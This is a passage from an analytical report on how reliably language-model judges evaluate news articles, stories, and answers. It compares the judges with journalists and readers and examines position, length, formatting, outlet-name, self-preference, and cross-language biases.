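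The corrected result is better than the reported one. Someone picking five of the 30 articles at random would match at least four of the editors' choices about once in 1,100 tries. The weaker models' results are less convincing. Three of the eight matched only two of the editors' choices, and random picking would do at least that well 18% of the time. The models also worked from English translations, so the study didn't test how they would rate the original articles.

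### Choosing between human and AI-written articles

NewsAgent is a benchmark in which AI systems research and write news stories, and a judge compares the results. To check the judge, Chien, Wang and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*, 2025) collected three articles on each of 100 news events: the original from the BBC or the Associated Press, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-4o-mini. The three possible pairs for each event gave 300 comparisons. Two annotators, whom the paper doesn't describe as journalists, chose the better article in each pair without knowing the source of either.

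The researchers dropped 17 pairs because the annotators disagreed or one of them called a tie. On the other 283, GPT-4 matched the human choice 53% of the time when the prompt only asked which article was better, about the same as guessing. Agreement rose to 72% when the prompt asked GPT-4 to first compare the articles on factual consistency, logical consistency, importance, readability, objectivity and journalistic style. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59% to 69%. The six-dimension prompt raised agreement much more than rubrics did for creative writing in LongJudgeBench, possibly because news has more agreed conventions to check.

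The two annotators agreed on at least 94% of the pairs, whereas trained writers comparing literary passages agreed about 70% of the time. Either the differences between these articles were obvious or the annotators were looking for the same few things. Their disagreements can't explain the judge's errors, since a perfect judge would have scored 100% on the pairs they agreed on. Chien and colleagues don't report how often the annotators chose the human article. The finding that human journalists did not rank first in the full benchmark therefore depends on a judge that disagrees with people on more than a quarter of pairs.

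The judge's verdicts on factual consistency are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 has to decide which article is "factually sound and correct" from a prompt that includes only the two articles. The stories date from June and July 2025, long after GPT-4's training, so it couldn't have learned about the events there either. In one example, the BBC reports that the footballer Kirsty Maclean has 10 caps for Scotland, while an AI version says "multiple caps". The judge can tell from the text that the BBC's wording is more precise, but not whether 10 is right. In effect, it rates how plausible the articles sound and whether they contradict each other.

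### Checking the facts

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about the news, not published articles, but it is useful because it measures sourcing, neutrality and truth separately. The human raters included journalists, fact-checkers and policy specialists, and the model that judged factual accuracy had access to the web. The researchers work for or with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of AI systems.

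Experts agreed well on what type of source an answer cited, such as a primary document or a news report (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83), and fairly well on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). They agreed much less on whether a factual claim was true (0.39). Many claims are vague. One was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and experts can reasonably differ over how much evidence that needs.

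The judges did best on neutrality, with an average F1 across labels of 0.85 (1 is a perfect score), followed by source type at 0.75 and truth at 0.69. The truth judge matched the experts' final verdict on 74% of about 300 claims. The experts had marked 80% of those claims as true, so a judge that called every claim true would have matched them more often but caught no false ones. The published figures imply that the truth judge caught about three quarters of the false claims and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true ones.

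Some of those rejections may have been right. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true, and found that the judge was correct or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of them. In one case, a chatbot had written that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts' verdicts are therefore an imperfect standard of truth, and a judge with a search engine can sometimes correct them.

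Wilde and colleagues then used their judges to score four leading models of spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest for the quality of its sources, but the judge that checked for truth found at least one false claim in 41% of its answers. GPT-5.5 scored lower on sources, and the judge found false claims in only 9% of its answers. Good sources evidently don't guarantee accurate answers, which is a reason to score the two separately. The size of the gap is less certain, because the judge of truth ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and a model may miss errors that it would make itself.

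### Rating an outlet by its name

Reputation is the easiest of the three to study, because a researcher can leave out the article altogether. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, gave three models the names of 27 American and 20 German outlets and asked how credible and how politically biased each one was. They compared the answers with expert ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and with surveys that divide the public by political leaning. These are the rank correlations for the credibility of the American outlets:

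| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings were close to the experts' and only weakly related to those of any part of the public. With 27 outlets, a correlation between about −0.38 and 0.38 could easily be chance, so Llama's correlation of −0.24 with the Republican ranking doesn't show that it reverses that ranking, even though the paper marks it as significant. No judge could agree closely with both the experts' and the Republicans' rankings, because the two have a moderate negative correlation of −0.47, though the paper doesn't count this as significant.

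In Germany, the correlations with experts were even higher, from 0.86 to 0.93. Correlations with the public varied by group, from 0.45 to 0.78 for people on the liberal left and from 0.17 to 0.43 for people who reject mainstream media. By contrast, the models' ratings of political bias correlated at 0.66 or more with every group in both countries, which suggests that people who disagree about whether to trust an outlet can still agree about which way it leans.

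The American credibility figures are not quite consistent with each other. The experts' ranking correlates at 0.77 with that of independents, and Mixtral's correlates at 0.84 with the experts'. A single ranking that close to the experts' would have to correlate at 0.30 or more with the independents', but Mixtral's correlates at 0.08. This is probably because the researchers questioned the models separately for each comparison, using the experts' answer scale in one and the public survey's in the other. If the models ranked the outlets differently on the two scales, part of the apparent gap between experts and public comes from the difference in scales.

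The models were given no articles, so their ratings can only have come from what they learned in training, which may include the expert ratings. GPT-oss-120b named Media Bias/Fact Check or the survey organisation AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore warn that the high correlations may not reflect any independent assessment.

In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave language models the homepages of 2,302 news sites. Three models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the sites that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini called a third of these unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. NewsGuard also considers editorial standards and corrections policies, which a homepage may not show. Because a homepage usually carries the outlet's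 name, the study can't show whether the models' judgements came from the homepage text or from information about the outlet in their training data.

### When the name changes the verdict on the text

Changing the outlet's name on an unchanged article separates the effect of the name from that of the text. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, screenshots of six neutral news articles under the names of eight outlets and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The odds of the model answering "yes" rather than "no" were about 550 to 1 under the name of *The New York Times* and about 1 to 100 under that of the *National Enquirer*.

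Page design may explain some of this, because the four prestigious outlets appeared in a broadsheet layout and the four others in a tabloid one. But the name had a large effect within the tabloid layout too, where the *Daily Mail* got a "yes" by about 4 to 1. The model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. In a further test, the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as whether the article was well sourced or full of warning signs. This is partly to be expected when the question is about the source, since an outlet's record is a reasonable thing to consider when deciding whether to trust it.

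*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of two stories had the higher journalistic standards. The stories had the same content but were attributed to different outlets. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain outlets, and instructions to ignore the source mostly failed. One model, GPT-4.1-Nano, chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the story carried the service's name, but 53% of the time when it carried its social media handle, @apfactcheck, apparently because the model didn't recognise the handle.

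A researcher who wants a judge to rate only the writing should remove the outlet's name, logo and web address from the article. If the judge is rating credibility, leaving them in may improve accuracy, because the outlet's reputation is evidence. But the judge may then pass a bad article from a respected outlet and reject a good one from an unfamiliar outlet.

### How few journalists have taken part

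Very little of this evidence compares judges with working journalists on published news. The largest such comparison in this report is the Public Service Algorithm study, which used 27 editors, 30 articles and models from 2024. NewsBench uses expert raters and newer models, but on chatbot answers, and the outlet studies use ratings of whole publications.

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, tested a different editorial skill, spotting leads worth pursuing. Three of the researchers rated the newsworthiness of 75 examples of newsrooms using AI, taken from trade articles. They agreed little (kappas between 0.03 and 0.29). Scores from five OpenAI models correlated with the average human rating at between 0.23 and 0.52, and were higher than the human scores. The best model, o4-mini, was within a point of the average human rating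 92% of the time, but giving every example the overall human average would have produced smaller errors by the study's own measure of fit.

The researchers then ran a system based on o3 on live news for a week, and one of them, a reporter who covers the subject, rated 20 of its leads. The average scores were similar, 3.27 for the model and 3.47 for the reporter, but the two gave the same score to only 26.7% of the leads and were within a point on 46.7%. These percentages match 4 and 7 leads out of 15, so the comparison apparently leaves out some of the 20. The model tended to overrate ideas that sounded technically new but were vague, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", and to underrate tools that were already making a difference in newsrooms. The reporter wanted case studies, named sources and details of how the tools worked before pursuing a story.

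## Experiments on what judges prefer when quality is held fixed

Liao and Cao put the same six articles under eight outlet names, so the writing couldn't explain why the model judged some outlets more trustworthy than others. Researchers test other features the same way, changing one, such as a text's position in the prompt, its length or its layout, and counting how many verdicts change. It is difficult to keep everything else the same. A longer version of an answer usually says slightly more, and headings can make it easier to read, so a preference for the changed version may be justified.

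Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several of these effects in the same five judges. The pairs of answers differed in one respect only, so the right verdict was always a tie. Each judge then got a bias score:

b = P(picks the version with the feature) − P(picks the other version).

A judge that picks the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, picks the shorter in 20 and calls a tie in 20 has a length score of 0.4. A score of 0 means no preference overall, and 1 means the judge picks the version with the feature every time.

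| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version | Formatted version, creative writing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

No judge scored above 0.04 for position. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the judges are not the leading models of late 2026.

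### Swapping two texts

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories and sees each pair in both orders. In 70 pairs it picks the same story both times. In 24 it picks whichever story comes first, and in 6 whichever comes second, so the order decides the verdict in 30 pairs. The position score is the share of pairs favouring the first position minus the share favouring the second, which is (24 − 6) / 100, or 0.18. If the 30 pairs had split 15 to 15, the score would be 0, although the order would decide just as many verdicts.

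Soumik's score of 0.04 or less therefore shows that the judges don't lean towards one position, but order could still matter. The score also comes from an easy test, in which the two texts were identical and the judge could call a tie. A judge that detects the duplicate will call a tie, even if order affects its choice between two different stories.

In the same paper, Soumik also tested the judges on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, the set of chatbot answers with human votes. Showing each pair in both orders turned 8% to 17% of the verdicts into ties, depending on the judge, because the two runs disagreed. The published counts imply a lean towards the first answer of about 0.02 to 0.07, assuming the first run gave the same verdicts as the plain test. So the lean is small on real pairs too, but the instability is not negligible.

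Position bias is much larger with stories. In LongJudgeBench, which retested pairs of creative writing in both orders, judges contradicted themselves on 11% to 79% of pairs. Order probably matters more with stories because the two texts are closer in quality. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (2025) also describes substantial position bias in all three judges on real answers. Soumik cites a 2026 test called JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the texts. Soumik's claim that position bias is now negligible is therefore too broad.

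When two texts are labelled A and B, a model may favour one because of its position or because of its letter. Swapping the texts doesn't show which, because the first text is still called A. A researcher would also have to try calling the first text B. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants a fair verdict, since showing the model both orders corrects for either bias.

### Length

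For the length test, Soumik had a model expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Three of the five judges preferred the longer version, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro most clearly. Training is a likely cause, because people who compare chatbot answers often prefer the fuller one, and a model trained on their choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

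Soumik also describes Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers, but its score of −0.12 may be chance, because a judge that picked at random on 50 pairs could easily score anywhere between −0.28 and +0.28. The difference between Claude and Llama is probably real, so some judges probably favour long answers more than others do. This test doesn't show that any judge prefers short ones.

Sixteen of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals, so Soumik scored each pair by actual length. But in those 16 pairs the longer text is the original answer, so a judge that picks it isn't rewarding padding.

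A second test checked whether the judges could tell when extra length was useful. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, and the judges picked the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. Counting how often a judge picks the longer of two ordinary texts therefore doesn't measure length bias, because the longer text may be better. In the News Quality Dataset, for example, the articles that people rated highly were also much longer.

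GPT-4o looks neutral on length in Soumik's test but not in *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), GPT-4o changed its verdict in 36.6% of tests when the researchers altered the length of an answer. The two results are compatible because a bias score subtracts one direction from the other, so a judge that often changes its verdict in both directions can still score near zero. A reversal rate counts every change, including those that any rewording might have caused. Interpreting the 36.6% therefore requires knowing how often GPT-4o's verdict changes when someone rewrites an answer at the same length.

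### Formatting

The largest effects in Soumik's study came from markdown, the symbols chatbots use to produce headings, bullet points and bold type. Each pair gave the same content with markdown and as plain prose, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, which means it picked the formatted version about 88% of the time, excluding ties.

These averages combine very different kinds of text. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the formatted version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference overall and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Each topic had only ten questions, so the individual figures are rough, but all five judges favoured formatting less in creative writing than they did on average. Markdown is therefore a much smaller concern when using a judge to grade short stories than the headline figure of 0.76 suggests.

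To check whether a judge that prefers formatting simply shares people's taste, Soumik and one volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 pairs. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference. Four of the judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o picked it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

Soumik says this confirms that the judges are biased. It is reasonable evidence that the judges favour formatting more than these two people did, but one of the two designed the study, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. The two people also saw finished headings and bullet points, whereas a language model normally receives the raw symbols. Elsewhere, Soumik accepts that structure may improve technical answers, which seems right, since a numbered list suits a proof better than a story.

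*Auditing the Judge* found a similar order of effects with a different method. EconoTimes reports that judges changed their verdict in 28.6% of cases on average when the researchers rewrote an answer as a comprehensive list. A more professional tone changed 15.4% of verdicts, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. The researchers had identified these features from 1,830 cases in which human raters unanimously disagreed with a judge, so the rates may be higher than in everyday use.

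### Searching for preferences nobody has listed

Position, length and formatting are standard entries in lists of judge biases. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges still includes all three, along with judges' tendency to give related models higher scores. These lists may be incomplete, because researchers can only test for preferences they have thought of.

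Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for features that mislead judges. They had one model rewrite the wrong answer in a pair to add a feature, then had the judge choose between the two answers and explain its choice. They used the judge's explanations of its mistakes to suggest further features. One was novelty, where a judge overvalues unusual information. When they then tested each feature on questions with objectively correct answers, the added features raised the error rate of seven small open models by 6.9 percentage points on average.

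That average is probably too high, because Lai and colleagues kept only the features that raised the error rate, by any amount, which favours results due to chance. They also report that larger models have fewer biases, based on 48, 27 and 19 confirmed features in three sizes of Qwen2.5, from smallest to largest. But the confirmed features raised errors by an average of 4.5 points in the smallest model and 10.1 in the largest. The smallest model was already close to guessing and had little room to get worse, so its lower average doesn't show that it resists these features.

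### What the corrections achieved

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt with no correction. The four main corrections were showing the judge each pair in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts differ, adding a five-part rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and combining all three. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on the 400 MT-Bench pairs. The rubric alone made no significant difference, so it is not in the table.

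| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

With 20 comparisons between a correction and the plain prompt, a few would look significant by chance. After adjusting for this, Soumik reports three significant gains in some parts of the paper and two in others, depending on the statistical test. The combined method's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are significant under both tests, but Claude's gain from reasoning first is significant under only one. The cheapest Gemini model had the highest agreement in the end, at about a tenth of a cent per verdict.

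Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from showing both orders comes from calling more ties. Human voters called a tie in 24% of the pairs, but Gemini did so in only 4% with the plain prompt, so it had to be wrong on most of the pairs that people called ties. The combined method raised its rate to 16%. Claude's improvement has a different cause. It already called ties as often as people did, though evidently on the wrong pairs, and it called fewer with the combined method.

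Ties also explain why showing both orders seemed to make the judges worse on a second test, LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. Agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. LLMBar has no ties, so the scoring counts a withheld verdict as an error. Soumik advises against showing both orders for this kind of material. That makes sense if the user needs a verdict every time, but someone who can pass doubtful pairs to a human reader would probably want to know which ones they are. Asking Claude to reason first, however, raised its agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

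Corrections that improved agreement did not always reduce bias. Reasoning first reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. The combined method, which improved agreement most, left Gemini's score almost unchanged at 0.74 and raised Claude's to 0.73. The combined method also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges, including GPT-4o, whose score rose from −0.04 to 0.28. No correction reduced length bias in every judge. Agreement and length bias may have risen together because the MT-Bench voters themselves preferred long answers, so a judge could agree with them more by favouring length.

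### Does a judge prefer its own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that language models could pick out their own text and tended to rate it higher, a tendency that became known as self-preference. According to the forum post *Manipulating Self Preference in LLMs*, early results showed that models favoured their own summaries even where human readers saw no difference in quality, and that the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured it.

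A model may not need to recognise its own writing to favour it, though. A commenter on a forum post of the 2024 paper pointed out that grading an answer partly means working out one's own answer and comparing the two. Two copies of the same model tend to reach the same answer, so one will approve of the other's work without knowing whose it is. A person grading their own earlier answer would do the same.

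A strong model may also prefer its own text because that text is better. If a judge picks its own stories in 70% of comparisons and readers pick them in 65%, only the extra five points need another explanation. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes this approach but replaces the readers with three other language models. This is cheaper, but it assumes that those models are not biased towards the texts themselves. The paper found that both the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of a judge's training affect self-preference.

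Another approach is to use only pairs of answers that are equal in quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Three human experts sorted a sample of the hardest cases into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

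Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded ρ, the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. They compared this with a baseline, ρ₀, from pairs of answers by other models, where they named one answer as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times. The self-preference score is the difference:

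β = ρ − ρ₀.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own answers more harshly than others', choosing them in only 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Some of these models were poor judges in general. When one answer was far better than the other, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking picked it barely more often than chance. This is hard to believe of two strong reasoning models, and the prompt may have caused it by demanding a single letter as the reply. Better models were not reliably fairer. Among the 13 that passed the researchers' test of basic competence, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured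 others and three did neither.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. When a judge compares answers by two other models, either answer can be the target, so a stable verdict counts as a hit half the time, whatever the reason for it. The baseline is therefore about half the share of stable verdicts and does not measure taste. A judge that prefers lists and also writes them will get a high β, even if it likes other models' lists just as much. The quality scores have a related weakness, because one of the two models that gave them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the strongest preference for formatting in Soumik's tests.

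A high β is still a reason not to let a model grade its own work, because the result is unfair whether the cause is authorship or style. But a high β is weaker evidence that the model responds to authorship itself. A stricter test would have the judge compare its own answer with another model's answer in the same style.

The researchers also tried a correction on four models with high scores. The judge compared the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity instead of rating each answer separately, and the answer that was better on most of these criteria won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. Most of this came from LongCat, where it fell by 69.9%, so the average fall for the other three must have been less than 20%.

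### Stories that readers rated nearly equal

A judge can also favour AI writing in general. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared 100 stories by Reddit users with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Human readers and one large open model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who wrote them.

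| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two sets of stories nearly equal, rating the AI stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11.

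Statistical significance makes the contrast between the judge and the readers look sharper than it is. On creativity, the judge's gap between human and AI stories was 0.10 points and the readers' was 0.11. The judge's gap was significant because its scores hardly varied, with every AI story getting a 5. Since the scale stopped at 5, the judge may also have had a larger preference than its scores could show. Qualities such as novelty, where the judge's gap was 0.70 and the readers' 0.15, are better evidence that the two differ. The judge favoured AI stories by more than the readers did on nine of the 11 qualities.

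This is a preference for AI writing. Tutone and colleagues call it self-preference, but the AI stories came from five models, and at most one of them can have been the judge. The human and AI stories also answered different prompts, so some of the difference may come from their subjects. The study used only one judge, so it can't show how common the preference is.

The judge did little better when it compared human stories with one another. Its scores correlated with the readers' at 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

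### Familiar text

One explanation for both kinds of preference is that judges reward text they find predictable. Researchers measure this with perplexity. At each word, or part of a word, a language model assigns a probability to what comes next, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of each of the N pieces of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. As Tech Times explains in *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a model's own writing is among the most probable text it can produce, so it should seem fluent to the same model when it acts as a judge.

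Tutone and colleagues found that the judge gave stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all 11 qualities. The relation was moderate even for originality and novelty, where one would expect unpredictable stories to do well. Human readers also slightly preferred predictable stories, so people partly share this taste.

These correlations fit the explanation but don't prove it. AI stories tend to be both predictable and polished, so a judge could be responding to the polish. Yang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Every model's own writing should be familiar to it, so if familiarity decided the verdict, every model should favour itself. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others disfavoured their own writing. Familiarity may still raise scores, but something else must outweigh it in those models.

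### Changing the judge's character

A judge's training may affect its preferences. Developers now train models to have a character, meaning a set of values and dispositions. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The scores varied with the judge's character, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family.

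So a judge's character can affect its grades without much favouritism towards similar authors. The judge might be stricter, or give some qualities more weight than others. This also complicates comparisons of judges from different countries. If a Chinese and an American model grade a story differently, the cause may be the character each company chose for its model rather than the culture behind the training data.

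### Averaging several judges

If judges have different biases, averaging their verdicts should cancel some of the errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UDA* (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment). They had ten models answer questions and judge one another, then turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by K × (result − expected result). If K is 32 and the two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

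The judges rated themselves anywhere from 21% below to 56% above the average rating the other judges gave them. To correct this, the researchers trained a small neural network to adjust the scoring based on how similar each answer was to what the judge had written. The network could reduce K, count a win as a partial win, or both. With K set to 10 and a win counted as 0.7, the winner would gain 2 points instead of 16. The training aimed to bring each judge closer to the average of all ten and used no human ratings.

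After the correction, the self-ratings ranged from 15% below to 4% above the other judges' average. The judges' average correlation with human ratings on a new set of questions rose from 0.651 to 0.812. But averaging the ten judges' uncorrected ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice for someone who can run all ten. The correction is more useful for improving a single judge once the training is done.

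When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the ten judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with people fell to 0.510, so agreement between judges is not a substitute for agreement with readers. The researchers also warn that averaging across judges keeps any bias that most of them share.

Models are likely to share biases because developers often train them on text from other models. Tech Times describes how this can lead a judge to favour a model trained on output from the judge or a closely related model, which researchers call preference leakage. The Decoder reports that judges also tend to favour models that make mistakes similar to their own.

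### Why a taste in style may matter across cultures

None of these experiments tests the effect of culture. Yang and colleagues worked mostly in English, Soumik's set compares only markdown with plain prose, and models wrote nearly all the texts. What follows about culture is therefore an inference.

Many features of style are conventions of a particular tradition. American newspapers made it standard to put the main event first, and a rubric that rewards this will mark down a report written for readers who expect a scene or some history before the news. Many Chinese and Japanese stories and essays follow a four-part pattern in which an unexpected turn comes in the third part, sometimes with no conflict leading up to it. A judge unfamiliar with this pattern might rate such a piece as badly organised. If judges reward predictable text, the traditions best covered by their training data would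 have an advantage, and averaging the scores of ten judges with similar training data would not remove it.

The effect could also be small. Claude's strong preference for formatting disappeared in creative writing, so at least some judges' preferences change with the kind of text, and they may also change for a familiar tradition. A preference for longer texts or for the text shown first could disadvantage any writer, and would become a cultural problem only if texts from one tradition tended to be shorter or to be shown second.

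The method from the start of this section could settle much of this. A researcher could write up the same events twice, once with the turn late and once with the main point first, and compare a judge's choice with the choices of readers from two countries.

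## The same content judged in different languages

All 14 judges in WritingPreferenceBench agreed with people less often on promotional writing in Chinese than in English, but the Chinese and English texts were different, so language may not be the reason. Researchers can better isolate the effect of language by translating one answer or summary into several languages and having the same judge grade each version. If the translations are equally good, every version deserves the same grade, and any difference comes from the language.

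This design has a weakness, because translation can change the quality of a text. A translator may tidy a clumsy sentence or flatten a lively one, and the translation then deserves a different grade. Some tasks can't be meaningfully translated, such as "write a sentence without the letter e", which makes no sense in Chinese. The design therefore suits facts better than style, since a sum has the same answer in Swahili and English but a joke may be funny in only one of them.

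### Correct answers in 25 languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) applied the design to five tasks: reading questions, maths problems, machine translation, summaries and replies in a dialogue. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, marked each text as correct or incorrect, and in a separate run graded it from 1 to 5. The instructions were in English and named the language of the text. Every text was the dataset's reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct", or a 5.

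The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3, with particularly poor consistency in low-resource languages. On maths, one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, which is no better than chance. The published results for all five judges average lower, at 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 on correct-or-incorrect verdicts.

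Neither size nor multilingual training clearly made judgements more consistent across languages. Versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters showed no steady trend in consistency as size increased. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for many languages, was about as consistent as the largest Qwen model, despite having less than half as many parameters. Because of this difference in size, the result is only weak evidence against multilingual training. A better test would compare the same model before and after multilingual training.

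### How 96% agreement can give a kappa of 0.14

GPT-3.5 marked 97.7% of the answers to the reading questions as correct, yet its kappa across languages was only 0.14. Because it approved nearly every answer, its verdicts in two languages would match by chance in about 95% of cases (0.977² + 0.023²). A kappa of 0.14 means they actually matched in about 96%.

Kappa is still useful here because it shows whether a judge rejects the same texts in every language. GPT-4o's verdicts matched across languages about 80% of the time on both maths and summaries, but its kappa was 0.24 on maths and 0.54 on summaries. It tended to reject the same summaries whatever the language, but it rejected different maths problems in different languages, which suggests that many of the maths rejections were mistakes in reading or calculation.

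The larger problem is that Fu and Liu's test contains no wrong answers, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect accuracy score and give the same verdict in every language.

### Newer judges, with wrong answers included

The same two researchers and a colleague fixed this in a later study, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026). They took 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages and had judges check one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The judges were GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheaper kind of model from TypeSafe AI that returns the probability of each possible verdict instead of writing text.

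They also tested the judges on chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, such as Mexican and European Spanish. For *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), native speakers had scored these answers from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with local culture, or local facts. The two right-hand columns of the table compare the judges with these native speakers.

| Judge | Exam answers: kappa across 23 languages | Exam answers: accuracy | Answer quality: picks the answer people rated higher | Answer quality: rank correlation with ratings |
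|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 96.1% | 72.0% | 0.30 |
| Jev | 0.81 | 89.6% | 74.6% | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 82.9% | 74.7% | 0.31 |

The gap between GPT-6.1's kappa of 0.95 and the 0.3 from 2025 is partly due to different rates of chance agreement. Half of the answers in the new test are wrong, so chance agreement is about 50% instead of up to 95%. A kappa of 0.95 then means that verdicts in two languages match about 97.5% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-3.5's verdicts on the reading questions. If GPT-3.5 had matched itself 96% of the time on a set where half the answers were wrong, its kappa would have been about 0.92. Newer judges are probably more consistent, but because the tasks also differ, we can't tell by how much from these two kappas.

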